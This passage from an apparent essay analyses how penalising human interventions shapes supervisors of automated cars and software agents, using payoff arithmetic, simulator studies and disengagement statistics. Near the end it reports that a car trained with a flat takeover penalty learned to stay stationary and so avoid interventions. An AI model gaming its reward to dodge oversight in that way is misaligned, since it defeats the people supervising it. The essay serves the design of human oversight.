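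| Driver doesn't avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Avoiding gains 9.53 points if a car is coming and loses 2.52 if none is. It is therefore the better choice only when the probability that a car is coming is above 2.52 ÷ (2.52 + 9.53), or 21%. If a system that is right 90% of the time advises against avoiding, the chance of a collision is about 10%, so the driver should follow the advice.

When 54 people made such decisions in a simulator without a time limit, their choices were worth 15.4% less on average than the best possible ones. In another study of 54 people, tight time limits led participants to choose the cautious option whatever the car advised. The ratings came from the larger group, so they may not match what each driver valued, and neither study varied the penalty for intervening. Still, the results suggest that a penalty would have the least influence in fast-moving situations, when people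 don't have time to weigh it.

Designers also can't assume that supervisors will work out the best threshold from the payoffs. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that people often can't identify the best settings for an alarm system, partly because the necessary information is hard to collect. Supervisors need similar information, including how often the system fails. Telling them the failure rate may help more than raising the penalty, because people in the dot experiment responded much better to probabilities than to rewards.

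### Missed failures and hesitation

The most serious side effect of a penalty is that it also discourages needed interventions. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) explores this with a model in which control passes between an AI and a human. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 75% to 125% of its baseline, the human was in control less, and incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 in runs that began under AI control and from 4.93 to 6.13 in runs that began under human control. The model's decisions were meant to be optimal given the costs, so the extra incidents resulted from the higher cost of human control rather than from confusion or carelessness.

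A penalty can also make supervisors hesitate. Suppose that waiting to see whether a Berkeley vehicle turns makes the supervisor certain but means that only 70% of removals come in time. For every 100 encounters, the three simplest strategies have these costs, measured in crashes:

- Removing every obstacle early costs 100k.
- Waiting and removing only the 20 undetected obstacles costs 20k + 6, because six removals come too late.
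- Never intervening costs 20.

Removing every vehicle gives the lowest total loss if k, the penalty for each removal, is below 0.075, and waiting gives the lowest loss if k is between 0.075 and 0.7. When k is 0.5, the loss is 16 for waiting and 50 for removing every vehicle. Above 0.7, the supervisor does best by letting vehicles crash, even when certain that they have failed to detect the obstacle, because a late removal carries a high penalty and may not work.

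A penalty in this middle range gives supervisors a reason to wait for evidence that shows whether they need to intervene. But it is safe only if they still have enough time to act after waiting, so it would work best with vehicles that turn early.

The right penalty for intervening may be tiny when failures are severe. Suppose a programmer takes two minutes to stop a software agent, check a command and restart it, while restoring a wrongly deleted database takes two working days. The stop takes about 0.2% as long as the restoration. If one such command in a thousand is destructive and the penalty reflects that ratio, the programmer should stop the agent as soon as the evidence favours "destructive" by about 2 to 1. If the penalty were half the penalty for a failure, the evidence would have to favour it by 999 to 1. The programmer would then make almost no needless stops, but would probably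 let the deletion through.

Some harm can't be undone, as when an agent sends private data to a stranger. A penalty designed for a game in which a crash loses the player a few points is a poor model for work that carries this risk. A designer could penalize supervisors for interrupting reversible work but not for stopping an agent before an irreversible action.

### Blame and the official record

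The score may hardly matter to supervisors who expect a crash to bring an investigation, a lawsuit or the loss of their job. Suppose these consequences make a crash ten times as bad for the supervisor as the crash penalty alone. An intervention penalty set at half the crash penalty then works like one set at 0.05 of it, which is low enough to justify removing every obstacle in the Berkeley task. To restore the intended balance, the designer would have to set the penalty for each removal at five times the crash penalty, which few people would consider fair.

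Supervisors can also have too little reason to intervene, as when a safety driver has to explain every takeover but expects the manufacturer to answer for any crash. Before setting a penalty, an employer should find out what supervisors think will happen to them after each kind of mistake.

Penalizing recorded interventions also gives people a reason to avoid recording them. A supervisor might nudge a robot without formally taking control, describe a rescue as a planned stop or set the robot to ask for help more often. Holstein and colleagues observed something similar when they offered a bonus. Participants sometimes chose to solve an image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer. The rate of matching answers was 17.3% without a bonus and 45.4% with a flat bonus. Some participants will have actually agreed with the AI, but others said they had submitted its answer for the money.

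Automatic logging would prevent some of this, but someone may still have to judge how to label each event. Public counts of disengagements by test vehicles have the same problem. If the public judges companies by how rarely their drivers take over, every takeover hurts the company's reputation, even one that prevents a crash. A company can improve its figure by building a better car, testing on easier roads or encouraging drivers to wait longer before taking over.

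The count also depends on which takeovers are included. Waymo counted every switch out of automated mode, which was a broader definition than California's. A broad definition includes many routine switches, while a narrow one excludes them but requires someone to decide which takeovers qualify. A company that makes this decision itself can lower its count without changing how its cars or drivers behave. Neither definition records the occasions when a driver should have taken over and didn't, so a low count could mean that the car rarely needs help or that the driver rarely intervenes.

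### Alternatives to a flat charge

The employer could refund the charge when a review finds that the intervention was needed. The supervisor then pays k only if the system would have coped, so the expected cost of intervening is k(1 − p), and the break-even probability falls to

k ÷ (1 + k).

With a half charge, refunds lower the break-even probability from 50% to 33%. The supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 would make 7.1 false positives and 5.1 misses per 100 encounters, compared with 3.6 and 7.6 without refunds. A full charge with refunds has the same break-even probability as a half charge without them, 50%.

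A smaller flat charge can therefore achieve any trade-off that a refund can, but the refund is fairer. Under the flat half charge, the supervisor's 16 interventions per 100 encounters bring a penalty equivalent to eight crashes, mostly for interventions that were needed. Under the full charge with refunds, the same decisions bring a penalty equivalent to only 3.6 crashes.

Deciding who gets a refund is hard because nobody sees what the system would have done without the intervention. If reviewers recognise only half of the needed interventions, the break-even probability under a full charge with refunds rises from 50% to 67%.

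An allowance lets supervisors intervene a fixed number of times without penalty. It is simple to run and lets them use their judgement without weighing a small penalty each time. But the number of failures varies by chance. In the worked example with a half charge, the supervisor intervenes an average of 16 times per 100 encounters. If 16 were a strict limit, a supervisor who kept to the same threshold would want to exceed it in more than four out of ten sets of 100 encounters, and could then do nothing about later failures.

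Supervisors may also use up a strict allowance on something minor, as most participants apparently did in one scenario of the tunnel experiment. An employer could avoid both problems by reviewing supervisors who exceed the allowance instead of preventing them from intervening.

Charging the team instead of the person makes sense when several people contribute to an intervention, such as when a fleet manager raises a problem and a remote operator handles it. If four people equally split both the charge for intervening and the loss from a failure, the break-even probability doesn't change, because each person's share of both falls by the same proportion. If they split the charge but one person takes all the blame for a failure, a charge of 0.5 falls to 0.125 for that person. In the Berkeley task, a charge that low would justify removing every obstacle.

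Penalizing the whole team may also make supervisors less tempted to hide interventions, since no individual's record suffers. But colleagues who lose points could pressure a cautious supervisor, and a careless supervisor may go unnoticed.

Another option is to vary the charge with how likely the system is to need help. This is the counterpart of Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus. People accepted 10.1% of the AI's answers when that bonus was available and 45.2% when it wasn't. But the bonus scheme also increased their mental load, and they completed fewer images (23.6 on average, compared with 25.4 without a bonus). A varying charge would also depend on the system's ability to predict its own failures. If a Berkeley vehicle hadn't detected an obstacle, its estimated need for help would be low, so the charge would be highest just when the supervisor needed to act.

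The designer can also penalize the system for interventions during training, so that it learns to avoid them. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a method for training automated cars with a human who can take over, shows how a fixed penalty can fail. When every takeover carried the same penalty, the car learned to stay where it started and didn't move during testing. Nobody has a reason to take over from a stationary car, though the paper suggests that badly timed takeovers may also have disrupted the learning.

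*HAIM-DRL* reduced the problem by making the penalty depend on how far the human's action differed from the car's. If the human brakes when the car was about to brake anyway, the software receives only a small penalty. The same comparison could help decide refunds for supervisors, because a takeover in which the human does what the system was already going to do was probably unneeded. The comparison wouldn't settle cases in which the two actions differ but both are safe.
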